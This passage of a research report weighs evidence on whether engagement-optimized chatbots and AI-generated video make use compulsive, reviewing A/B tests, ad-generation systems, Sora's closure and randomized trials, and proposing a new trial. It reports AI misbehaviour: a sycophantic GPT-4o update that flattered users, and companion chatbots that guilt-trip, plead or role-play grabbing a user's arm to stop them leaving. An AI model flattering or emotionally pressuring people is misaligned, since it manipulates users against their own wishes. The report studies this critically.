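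According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward when training an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The resulting model was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people, flattering them, validating their doubts and urging them toward impulsive actions.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in small A/B tests seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

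We don't know whether the flattery increased use. OpenAI looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, but its account gives no figures, and the update was live for only a few days. The update also combined the new ratings with other changes, including to the chatbot's memory, and OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the flattery. The episode is better evidence that a change can make a model worse while winning users' immediate approval, and that a company can miss this even when it runs A/B tests.

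### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Meta's chatbot said goodbye too readily, but some companion chatbots try to stop people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the chatbot, and then said goodbye.

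In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others pleaded, hinted at a secret or role-played grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, never did this.

De Freitas and colleagues suspect companies may build in these tactics, since most of the apps earn more when people stay longer. But their audit can't show why the chatbots replied as they did. A chatbot trained on fiction might produce a clingy character just because fiction contains many of them. The rate of these tactics was 59% for PolyBuzz and 57% for Talkie, but only 13.5% for Chai, the lowest of the five. Chai may have changed its system since 2023, but its low rate is some evidence that optimizing a chatbot to keep users writing doesn't inevitably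 produce guilt trips.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, then had to send a farewell and received a randomly assigned reply. Participants could then leave or continue chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average further time | Average further messages |
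|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it hasn't had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics increased both measures. The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but time increased at most about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98.

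Enjoyment didn't statistically account for any of the extra use. Curiosity helped explain why the promise of one more thing worked, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they were leaving, so some of the extra engagement consisted of further attempts to say goodbye.

The experiment is strong evidence that a single generated reply can lengthen a conversation. It is weaker evidence about people who want to leave, because the participants said goodbye on instruction and some may have been happy to continue. The experiment also lasted only one session. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them might prolong a conversation but later lose the customer.

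These tactics would probably add little to average use. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell. If 37% of farewells received a manipulative reply and each such reply added 40 seconds, close to the average in the experiment, the average conversation would grow by only about 2 to 3.5 seconds. Almost all of that increase would come from people who had just said they were leaving, and a company that looked only at averages might not notice it.

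### Generated ads at Kuaishou and TikTok

The companies with the largest published tests of optimized video have used it for advertising. One of them is Kuaishou, which runs a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe a system that generates ads from predictions of what each user wants. One of their examples is a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby care and good-value shopping. The system works in five steps:

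1. It describes each existing video with eight code numbers, four for what the video shows and four for its style.
2. A recommender uses the woman's profile and history to predict the codes of a video she would respond to. A system that only selects would now look for an existing video with similar codes.
3. A language model instead turns the predicted codes, together with details of the product, into a shot-by-shot script.
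4. Three software agents plan the visuals, sound and effects, and use other tools to make the video. They can go through up to two rounds of revision.
5. The ad runs, and the system records whether people click, like, save or buy. Because these responses are rare, it also uses predictions of engagement from the platform's existing ranking models. Both feed into the next round of training.

The training objective puts user feedback first and treats the other goals as minimum standards:

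reward = feedback − a × (shortfall in match) − b × (shortfall in quality)

"Match" is how well the ad fits the predicted interest, and a and b set the size of the penalties. As an invented example, suppose b is 1. An ad that scores 6 for feedback but falls 2 points short on quality gets a reward of 4, while an ad that scores 5 for feedback and meets both standards gets 5. Once an ad meets both standards, only a higher feedback score can raise its reward.

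The system is slower and less personal than these steps suggest. Making a video takes much longer than predicting an interest, so the system doesn't make one for the woman on the spot. It shows her a stored video with the right codes. If there isn't one, it shows her the closest match and puts the missing video in a queue to be made. Anyone else with the same predicted codes can see the same video. Khraishi and colleagues, who compared such content to heroin, had in mind something that would respond to one person within seconds.

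In Kuaishou's test, the full system earned 1.87% more revenue than a strong recommender that selected only from existing ads. About half of this gain came from a better recommender, although Cheng and colleagues credit it to personalized generation. When they improved the codes and still showed only existing ads, revenue rose by 0.90%. Adding generation and the new training raised it by about another 0.96% (1.0187 ÷ 1.0090 = 1.0096). Some of that further gain may also have come from a better recommender, because the new training changed the recommender too.

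The live results don't include time spent. Revenue is a poor substitute for it, because an ad can earn more by persuading people to leave the feed and click through to a shop. The test therefore shows that generation can make advertising slightly more profitable, but not that it keeps people watching longer.

ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has published a cleaner test of optimization itself. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a system that makes TikTok ads by editing an advertiser's footage, generating new clips or mixing the two. To collect training data, they made groups of 12 videos for the same product, showed them to viewers at random and recorded the clicks. They then trained the system to make videos more like those that got more clicks, and also rewarded it for meeting human standards of quality.

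Compared with the same system before this training, the click-through rate rose by 2.72%, so 1,000 clicks would become about 1,027. The conversion rate, roughly the share of clicks that led to a purchase or another result the advertiser wanted, rose by 2.63%. Bu and colleagues don't report time spent or how these ads performed against ads made by people.

They also found that clicks are hard to predict. Given the best and worst performers from a group of ads, a model trained on click data picked the better performer 61% of the time. A model trained on human judgments of quality did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance. These results make a sudden leap in the ability to capture viewers' attention seem unlikely for now, although small improvements can add up over many rounds of training. The 53% figure also suggests that, among videos like these, the ones people click on are often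 not the ones people consider better.

### Why Sora closed

The decline of OpenAI's Sora app is some evidence that generated video is not unusually hard to resist. OpenAI launched the app in September 2025 for making and sharing AI-generated clips, including clips that put users' friends into invented scenes. Monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in March that it would close the app.

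Downloads count new installations, so they don't measure how long existing users stayed. Someone who installed Sora in October and watched it for an hour every night would not be counted in the February figure. Still, if many people had been using the app compulsively, it would probably have kept attracting new users for at least a few months.

Computing cost is the best-supported reason for Sora's closure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the heavy computing demands of video generation as one reason, according to *OpenAI奥特曼自曝沉迷短视频* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* says OpenAI closed it while cutting server-intensive "side projects", as xAI and Google were pressing ahead. If OpenAI now wants Sora back, it presumably doesn't think the public has rejected generated video. *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, from the Chinese outlet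 腾讯科技, attributes the closure to both computing costs and falling downloads.

Cost can explain why OpenAI closed the app but not why fewer people were installing it. Disputes over rights might help explain the drop in installs. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) prohibits clips that use living people's likenesses without consent or that may infringe copyright. If early users had come to make videos of celebrities and famous cartoon characters, enforcing such rules would have made Sora less fun for them. This is plausible, but we would need figures from before and after the restrictions to know how much they mattered.

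OpenAI said in *Sora 2* that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the Sora app to encourage people to create. The ranking favored clips that might inspire users to make their own, although it could also draw on views and likes. Sora's decline therefore can't show that optimizing generated video for viewing time would fail.

This design may also have made Sora expensive to run. Another minute of viewing on a feed like TikTok costs the company little, because the clips already exist. But OpenAI most wanted Sora's users to make clips, and it had to generate a new video each time they did. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* reports that people who loved the app lost surprising amounts of time to making clips, more than to watching them. For many others, the novelty of making clips may have worn off.

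Altman had more trouble with human-made videos. He said he became "addicted" to TikTok while studying it for Sora, and deleted it after scrolling for three hours one Saturday (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*). The article's headline also says OpenAI closed Sora "for the same reason", but its summary attributes the closure to computing costs.

Altman had also said that OpenAI would close Sora if it didn't improve users' lives, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app*. OpenAI planned to poll users regularly about their wellbeing but doesn't appear to have published the answers. Those answers would be more informative than the download figures, especially if OpenAI could match them to how long each person used the app.

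### Generated against human-made video

Meta is better placed than OpenAI to compare generated video with ordinary video, because it runs both Reels and Vibes, its feed of generated clips. But Meta doesn't appear to have published how long people spend on Vibes. A simple comparison with Reels would be misleading anyway, since Reels has had years to build up its stock of clips and its users chose to use it.

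Nobody appears to have published a field experiment that randomly assigned people to generated or human-made videos in otherwise identical feeds and measured watch time. The closest is Kuaishou's experiment, in which generating content as well as selecting it raised revenue by at most about 1% over selection alone. The claim that generating content increases use more than selecting it does is therefore almost untested.

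The Kuaishou result could overstate or understate the gain for entertainment. An advertiser may have only a few videos for a product, so generation can fill gaps that hardly exist in TikTok's vast stock of clips. If so, the gain for entertainment could be even smaller than 1%. It could also be larger, because an ad has to sell something, while generated entertainment can show whatever holds attention. Generators are also improving, and one that responds within seconds might do things that Kuaishou's can't.

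The claim that optimization increases use has stronger support. Chai's tests support it directly for companion chatbots, and ByteDance's test supports it for clicks on generated ads. Companies are more likely to publish tests that succeed, so typical gains are probably smaller than these. But it is easy to believe that use would increase, since a company that measures use and keeps whichever version raises it should usually see more use. Meta could have trained its chatbot on return visits instead of hearts, and Han and colleagues name retention and engagement among the goals they want to optimize for next.

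## What randomized trials of chatbots found

An A/B test can show that people sent a chatbot more messages, but not whether they felt lonelier a month later or had trouble stopping. Some academic trials have come closer to answering those questions. In two large trials, researchers gave people different versions of a chatbot for four weeks. In a third, researchers paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI.

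### Voice, text and personal conversation

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The team came from the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and from OpenAI. They asked each participant to use a specially created account for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned two things:

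- **The mode.** Some people typed. Others talked to a voice with a professional, emotionally distant personality, or to one with a more engaging personality.
- **The conversation.** Some people got a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory. Others got a practical one, such as budgeting, or no topic at all.

This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

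Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected any of the four outcomes, although the assignments did change what people and the chatbot said to each other.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, summarized an earlier analysis as showing that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for how long people had used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because an engaging voice may keep lonely people talking for longer. If it does, voice and text users with equal minutes are no longer similar groups, and the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. The revised analysis, which found no significant effects, is the one to rely on.

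The trial doesn't rule out small effects, though. Each mode had about 327 users, so comparing two modes could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting scores. Leaving Facebook improved people's mood by only 0.06 SD in the large election trial, and an effect that small could easily have gone unnoticed. The team also recruited 2,539 people but ended up with 981, and those who stayed for the month may have responded differently from those who left.

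All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. According to Phang and colleagues, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialized less, and either change might have happened without a chatbot.

### Why heavier users fared worse

Participants could use the chatbot as much as they liked beyond the required five minutes a day. Most stayed near the required total of 140 minutes, but a few far exceeded it. Whatever their assigned condition, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, those who used it most socialized less by the end and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use.

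The researchers assigned the mode and the topic of participants' ChatGPT conversations, but not how long they used it. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* acknowledges that this design can't establish causation for factors such as duration of use, so the trial doesn't show that long hours with ChatGPT harm people.

Suppose a participant's partner moves out in the second week. She has empty evenings, so she talks to the chatbot more, and she is lonelier at the end of the month than at the start. Her results would look like this even if the chatbot had helped her a little. Random assignment should make breakups about equally common among voice and text users, but not among heavy and light users. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day wouldn't correct for the breakup either, because it happened later.

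Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, by which time people prone to either might already have changed. They also found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it. Trust and attraction could lead to heavy use, result from it, or both.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes might still be partly causal. But when Allcott and colleagues compared correlational estimates like this one with the randomized result for Facebook, some had the wrong sign. To measure the effect of time spent, researchers would have to assign it, for example by asking some people to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for 40.

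The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, which is also the condition most like a commercial companion. This deserves a follow-up, but that tenth contains only about 98 people, or 11 per condition if use were unrelated to condition, so a few extra people could have put this condition first by chance.

### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT's logs

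Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT, concentrating on Advanced Voice Mode, its feature for spoken conversation. They compared a random sample of the feature's users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on any one day. They analyzed over three million conversations. To protect privacy, they had a language model check the transcripts for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

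Most of these signs were rare even among power users. Of about 6,000 who mainly spoke English, most showed a typical sign in almost none of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In a survey of 4,076 users, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

The researchers followed the power users for up to three months. For most of those with at least 14 days of use, the signs stayed level or became less frequent, but for a small group they became more frequent. This is some evidence that heavy users don't typically become more attached over time. The logs don't show whether the chatbot or something else in these users' lives caused the increase in the small group.

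If emotional use is this concentrated, a trial of ordinary adults will include few of the people most likely to be affected, and its average results will be weak evidence about them. Emotional use also differs from compulsive use. Someone can talk affectionately to a chatbot for ten minutes and then stop. Tomasz, the hypothetical user who talks to his companion until three in the morning, might never tell it that he had meant to stop at midnight, and then no analysis of the transcript would find his problem.

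### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

The engaging voice in the MIT trial got its personality from written instructions, which are hard to adjust in measured amounts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary a chatbot's "relationship-seeking" behavior by degrees. This behavior includes joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, confiding in the user and showing an interest in the relationship. Kirk works at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

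A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector, v, is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength. Suppose three of the activations are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the matching entries in v are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6. The activations become 2.2, −0.9 and 0.2 when λ is 0.5, and 1.6, −1.2 and 1.1 when λ is −1. The later layers then use the altered activations, which changes the chatbot's style.

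To find v, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. An algorithm adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, otherwise stayed the same. The trial used five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal behavior) to 1 (very warm).

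In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies remained coherent. When simulated users asked chatbots to change their manner, the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models following written instructions shifted by about four points.

The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a vector strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of strengths. Some of the apparent effects of the chatbot's friendliness may therefore be effects of its tendency to agree with users.

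### What four weeks of conversation changed

The full experiment had 3,534 British participants. 2,028 signed up for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Within each group, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the strength of the steering, the subject (emotional matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

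The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, using averages from the four-week group. All the answers were on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
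| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm versions appealed to people partly because they were new. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. A company that chose between the two after a single conversation would overestimate the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. Training on hearts or thumbs-up ratings could lead to the same mistake, because these also record reactions in the moment.

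Still, people tired only a little of the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the cold chatbots rose by slightly more as people got used to them, and this rise accounted for over half of the narrowing of the gap between the two.

Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions. It rose slightly faster for the warm ones, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Most of the increase came in the final week, when the conversations ended for good, along with a paid routine that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed. The 6-point difference between warm and cold versions is stronger evidence of attachment than this increase over time, because both groups were losing the same routine and pay.

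After a month of repeated use, people who had talked to a warm chatbot said they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to a cold one. A single session had no significant effect on this. Nobody checked whether people acted on their stated intentions.

The researchers included one test of behavior at the end, when participants could finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot before its servers shut down. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who didn't. But the rate of goodbyes didn't differ significantly overall between warm and cold chatbots, and some people may just have been polite.

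Appeal, attachment and demand for companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because a chatbot that gushes about its feelings puts people off. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with substance addictions, in which larger doses typically deepen dependence. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at 0.28. A company that optimized for appeal might make such a model somewhat warmer, but would have reason to stop well before the maximum.

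People found the chatbot about as likeable, engaging and helpful with the memory feature as without it, even though they clearly noticed the difference, rating its apparent memory at 84 with the feature and 33 without. This is only slight evidence against the argument that tailoring will make generated content irresistible, because remembering that someone has a difficult boss is a much weaker kind of tailoring than learning which replies keep that person talking.

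A month with a warm chatbot did not improve wellbeing either. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of ±0.05, so an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook is unlikely. The difference in social health, 0.04 SD, was not significant. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those assigned emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those assigned politics.

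### Did a quarter of users start to want more and like less?

Some theories of addiction distinguish wanting from liking, and hold that a person can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in individuals. They estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at the end of the week had risen or fallen over the month, treating sadness as a measure of wanting. They then sorted people into four groups.

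| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% | 59.0% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% | 41.1% |
| Total | 68.2% | 31.9% | |

The paper says the 23.0% whose liking fell while their sadness rose showed signs of "dependency formation". That sounds as if almost a quarter of ordinary adults had started to become dependent in a month.

But everyone has to go into one of the four groups, so if nobody's feelings had changed and the answers varied only at random, each group would get about 25%. Sadness rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%. If these trends were unrelated, we would expect 0.682 × 0.411 = 28.0% in the "dependency" group. The actual figure, 23%, is lower because liking and sadness tended to move in the same direction. It is therefore no evidence that wanting rose while liking fell more often than chance would produce.

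The sorting behind the 23% figure is also based only on the direction of each trend, not its size. Someone whose liking slipped from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 5 to 6 would count as showing signs of dependency. Kirk and colleagues ran further checks that took size into account. The sadness trend rests on at most four answers per person, the last given as the study was ending.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, wanting is a pull that people may not consciously feel. Someone can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling any pull to book another.

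The paper's second claim is that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed the dependency pattern. This claim is better supported than the first, because random fluctuation should affect both groups equally. One in 23 is 4.3 percentage points, which, combined with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, implies that roughly 21% of the cold group and 25% of the warm group showed the pattern. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.05, so the result is borderline.

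The comparison with cold chatbots makes this result hard to interpret. People came to like the cold chatbots more over time, so many of them could not count as showing dependency, which requires liking to fall. Suppose two participants both feel a little sadder when the study ends. One had a cold chatbot that he came to like more, and the other had a warm one that he came to like slightly less. Only the second counts as showing dependency, although both want their chatbots equally. The extra cases among people with warm chatbots could therefore arise without warmth making anyone want their chatbot more.

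When the researchers compared warm chatbots and emotional topics with cold chatbots and politics, they found one extra case for every 11 people (p = 0.002). This result is much less likely to be due to chance, but the same difficulty applies, because emotional conversations also started out more appealing and lost their advantage. Kirk and colleagues use the epidemiological term "number needed to harm" for these figures. They count anyone in the group as harmed, whether or not anything bad happened to that person.

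The average results are more convincing than the four groups. They show that a warmer chatbot leaves people somewhat more attached, without making them healthier or happier. They can't show whether people lose control, because the sessions were compulsory and participants couldn't binge on the chatbot. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, and allowed them to miss only one session a week.

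The smaller trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* also required daily use. Its 183 participants either used a chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends, but the researchers didn't assign people to see it that way, so that perception may not be the cause.

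### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can study how chatbots affect existing users by having them stop using chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

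Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that stopped for longer. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. The longer break also led people to report more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). Their working hours didn't change significantly.

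Zhao and colleagues think AI had been replacing small exchanges between people. Without it, some participants asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. In written answers, 7.7% of the group without AI described asking a person something they would otherwise have asked AI, and 18.8% said they had sought more interaction in general. But 42.3% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

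This might also explain why a chatbot's warmth had so little effect on social health. If chatbots make people lonelier by answering questions they would have asked a friend, a cold chatbot could cause about as much loneliness as a warm one. A trial in which everyone uses a chatbot would miss this effect.

The results for mood were less clear. Stopping had no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing, but Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the social media trials. At the follow-up, the estimated improvement in emotional state was 0.08 SD, slightly more than the benefit of leaving Facebook but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

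The evidence for the fall in loneliness also has weaknesses. People knew which group they were in, and those who stopped for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for those who stopped for one day. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for dropouts statistically, but this can't fully correct for people whose loneliness changed in ways the earlier surveys didn't predict.

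The follow-up suggests that self-reports may have been too positive. People who had stopped for two weeks reported using AI less than the other group, by 0.43 SD, but the ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference. The records are noisy and cover only one product, so the self-reports and the records could both be accurate. But if people exaggerated how far they had cut down, they might also have exaggerated how sociable they had become.

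### Why a benefit from stopping is not evidence of compulsion

If the fall in loneliness is real, it shows that these people were slightly lonelier with AI than without it, but not that they couldn't stop using it. Nadia, the hypothetical translator who spends six hours a day with a chatbot, might talk to her colleagues more if it disappeared. She could benefit in this way even if she had always found it easy to stop.

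A person can also use a chatbot compulsively and not feel better soon after stopping. Tomasz might feel lonelier during his first two weeks without his companion because he was used to its company in the evenings. A trial that measured only loneliness would then seem to show that the chatbot was good for him.

The share of people who managed to stop is more relevant to compulsion. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished the main study, 214 (81%) complied fully. Counting everyone who dropped out as a failure would lower this to 70%. Either figure suggests that most regular users can go without AI for two weeks if paid to. But the browser extension made stopping easier, and Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who were willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who would have found it hardest. On the other hand, some of those who slipped may have used AI to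 meet a deadline rather than because they craved it.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but daily time with AI made no difference to the effect. If compulsive use were causing the loneliness, we might expect the heaviest users to benefit most. The pattern fits better with a gradual change in whom people turn to for help, although minutes of use are only a rough measure of compulsion. Participants' scores on questions about problematic use had fallen in both groups by the follow-up, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.079).

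None of these three trials compared a chatbot trained to increase engagement with one that wasn't, or tested whether people could keep to a limit they had set for themselves. The trials also differ in how freely people could use the chatbot.

| Trial | What the researchers varied | Could people use the chatbot freely? | Did they measure loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 981 people | Text or voice, the voice's personality and the type of conversation | Partly: five minutes a day required, more allowed | Only through a questionnaire on problematic use |
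| Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 people in the four-week part | Warmth, subject and memory | No: fixed weekday sessions, with pay | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, 625 people | 14 days or one day without AI assistants | Yes, except during the assigned break | Only through questions on problematic use |

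## What evidence would settle the question

To learn whether engagement optimization makes generated content compulsive, researchers would have to assign the optimization at random, let people use the product as much as they liked, and measure who lost control of their use. No published trial appears to have done all three. The trial proposed below would do all three. It was designed for this report but borrows several parts from the studies already described.

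### Four versions of one feed

The trial would give adults a free short-video app for six months and randomly assign each of them to one of four versions. Two versions would select from clips made by people, and two would generate clips for the viewer. Within each pair, one version would optimize for minutes watched and the other for the ratings viewers gave later.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, first-session ratings exaggerated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot, so this app would wait until the next day to ask for ratings. It would ask people how satisfied they were with the time they had spent on it, even if they had spent none. If it asked only about days with some use, a feed that drove away everyone who might regret using it could still score well.

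The interface, clip length, topics and loading speed would be the same in all four versions. The stock of human-made clips would have to be very large. If the researchers licensed only 10,000 clips, the generated feed might get more use just because viewers had run out of good human-made ones. The trial would therefore probably need a partner such as Meta, which runs both kinds of feed.

A video feed suits this design better than a companion chatbot, because nobody has a stock of human-written replies to whatever a user might say next. Researchers could still run half the trial with chatbots by varying only what the system is trained to increase.

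Six months is long enough for novelty to wear off and slower effects to appear. When Zhao and colleagues had people stop using AI, the difference in daily social contact between the groups widened over the two weeks. Differences in how competent and independent people felt became significant only at the follow-up, two weeks after everyone could use AI again.

People could watch as much or as little as they liked, or delete the app. The researchers would still count those who deleted it in their original group. Otherwise, a version that bored casual viewers into leaving would seem to have a higher share of compulsive viewers.

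### What generation adds to optimization

Suppose that after six months the trial found these shares of compulsive users. The numbers are invented.

| | Tuned for later ratings | Tuned for time spent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made clips | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Generated clips | 2% | 6% | 4 points |

Optimizing for time spent added 2 points when the system could only select clips and 4 points when it could generate them. The 2-point difference between those increases is called the interaction, and it measures how much more harm the same optimization does when the system can generate content.

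Comparing only the two time-tuned feeds would give the same answer here, but only because the other two feeds have the same rate. Suppose the generated feeds had instead produced 5% without tuning and 7% with it. The direct comparison would show a 3-point difference between generated and human-made clips, but tuning for time would have added 2 points for both kinds, so the interaction would be zero. Something else about generated clips, such as their strangeness, would be holding people. That would matter, but a rule against optimizing for time wouldn't fix it.

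In any trial of this kind, many viewers will notice that their clips are generated, and someone who has read that such content is "digital heroin" may report more trouble stopping. If this affects reports equally for both generated feeds, it cancels out of the interaction.

Researchers would have to decide in advance to compare increases in percentage points rather than ratios. Suppose tuning a feed for time spent raised cases from 2% to 4% with human-made clips and from 3% to 6% with generated ones. Both rates would have doubled, so an analysis of ratios would show no interaction, but tuning would have harmed one more person in every 100 with generated clips than with human-made ones.

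None of this would show whether any of the feeds is worse than having no feed. A fifth group without the app could answer that question.

### Telling compulsion from enjoyment

More viewing wouldn't count as harm by itself, so the trial would use six measures that should distinguish Ruth, who happily watches three hours of furniture restoration a day, from someone like Tomasz, who keeps reinstalling an app he has tried to quit.

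| Measure | What Ruth would show | What Tomasz would show |
|---|---|---|
| Planned against logged use | Watches about as much as she planned | Repeatedly watches far more than he planned |
| Price paid for a limit | Would pay nothing | Might pay, if he foresees the problem |
| Attempts to cut down | None, or successful ones | Several failures |
| Use after reporting harm | Reports no harm, or cuts back | Reports harm and continues as before |
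| Interview with a clinician | Control intact | Impaired control and continued use despite harm |
| The two weeks after access ends | May miss the app | Feels repeated urges to open it |

For the first measure, people would write down each Sunday how much they wanted to watch in the coming week, and the app would log how much they watched. Writing this down might itself change their behavior, so the researchers would ask only a random half of each group to do it. They would also honor only a few of the offers to pay for a limit, chosen by lottery. If everyone who wanted a limit got one, the limits could prevent the compulsive use that the trial is meant to measure.

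The logs should record how often people open the app as well as how long they stay, because *Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that session length did not reliably distinguish dependent chatbot users from others. The study also found that existing dependence scales did not match participants' own reports of being dependent. Either the scales or the participants could be wrong, which is a reason to have clinicians assess dependence too.

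The clinicians wouldn't know which feed a person had used. They would interview everyone whose questionnaire answers suggested a problem, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many cases the questionnaire had missed. The main outcome would be a confirmed case of compulsive use lasting at least three months. They would separately record whether the person met the stricter criteria for a disorder.

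Craving is the hardest of the six to measure well. Kirk and colleagues' question about sadness was an imperfect substitute. Their separate measure of reliance came closer because it included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. Reliance scores, out of 100, were 2.7 points higher for warm chatbots than for cold ones, and 8.6 points higher for emotional topics than for political ones.

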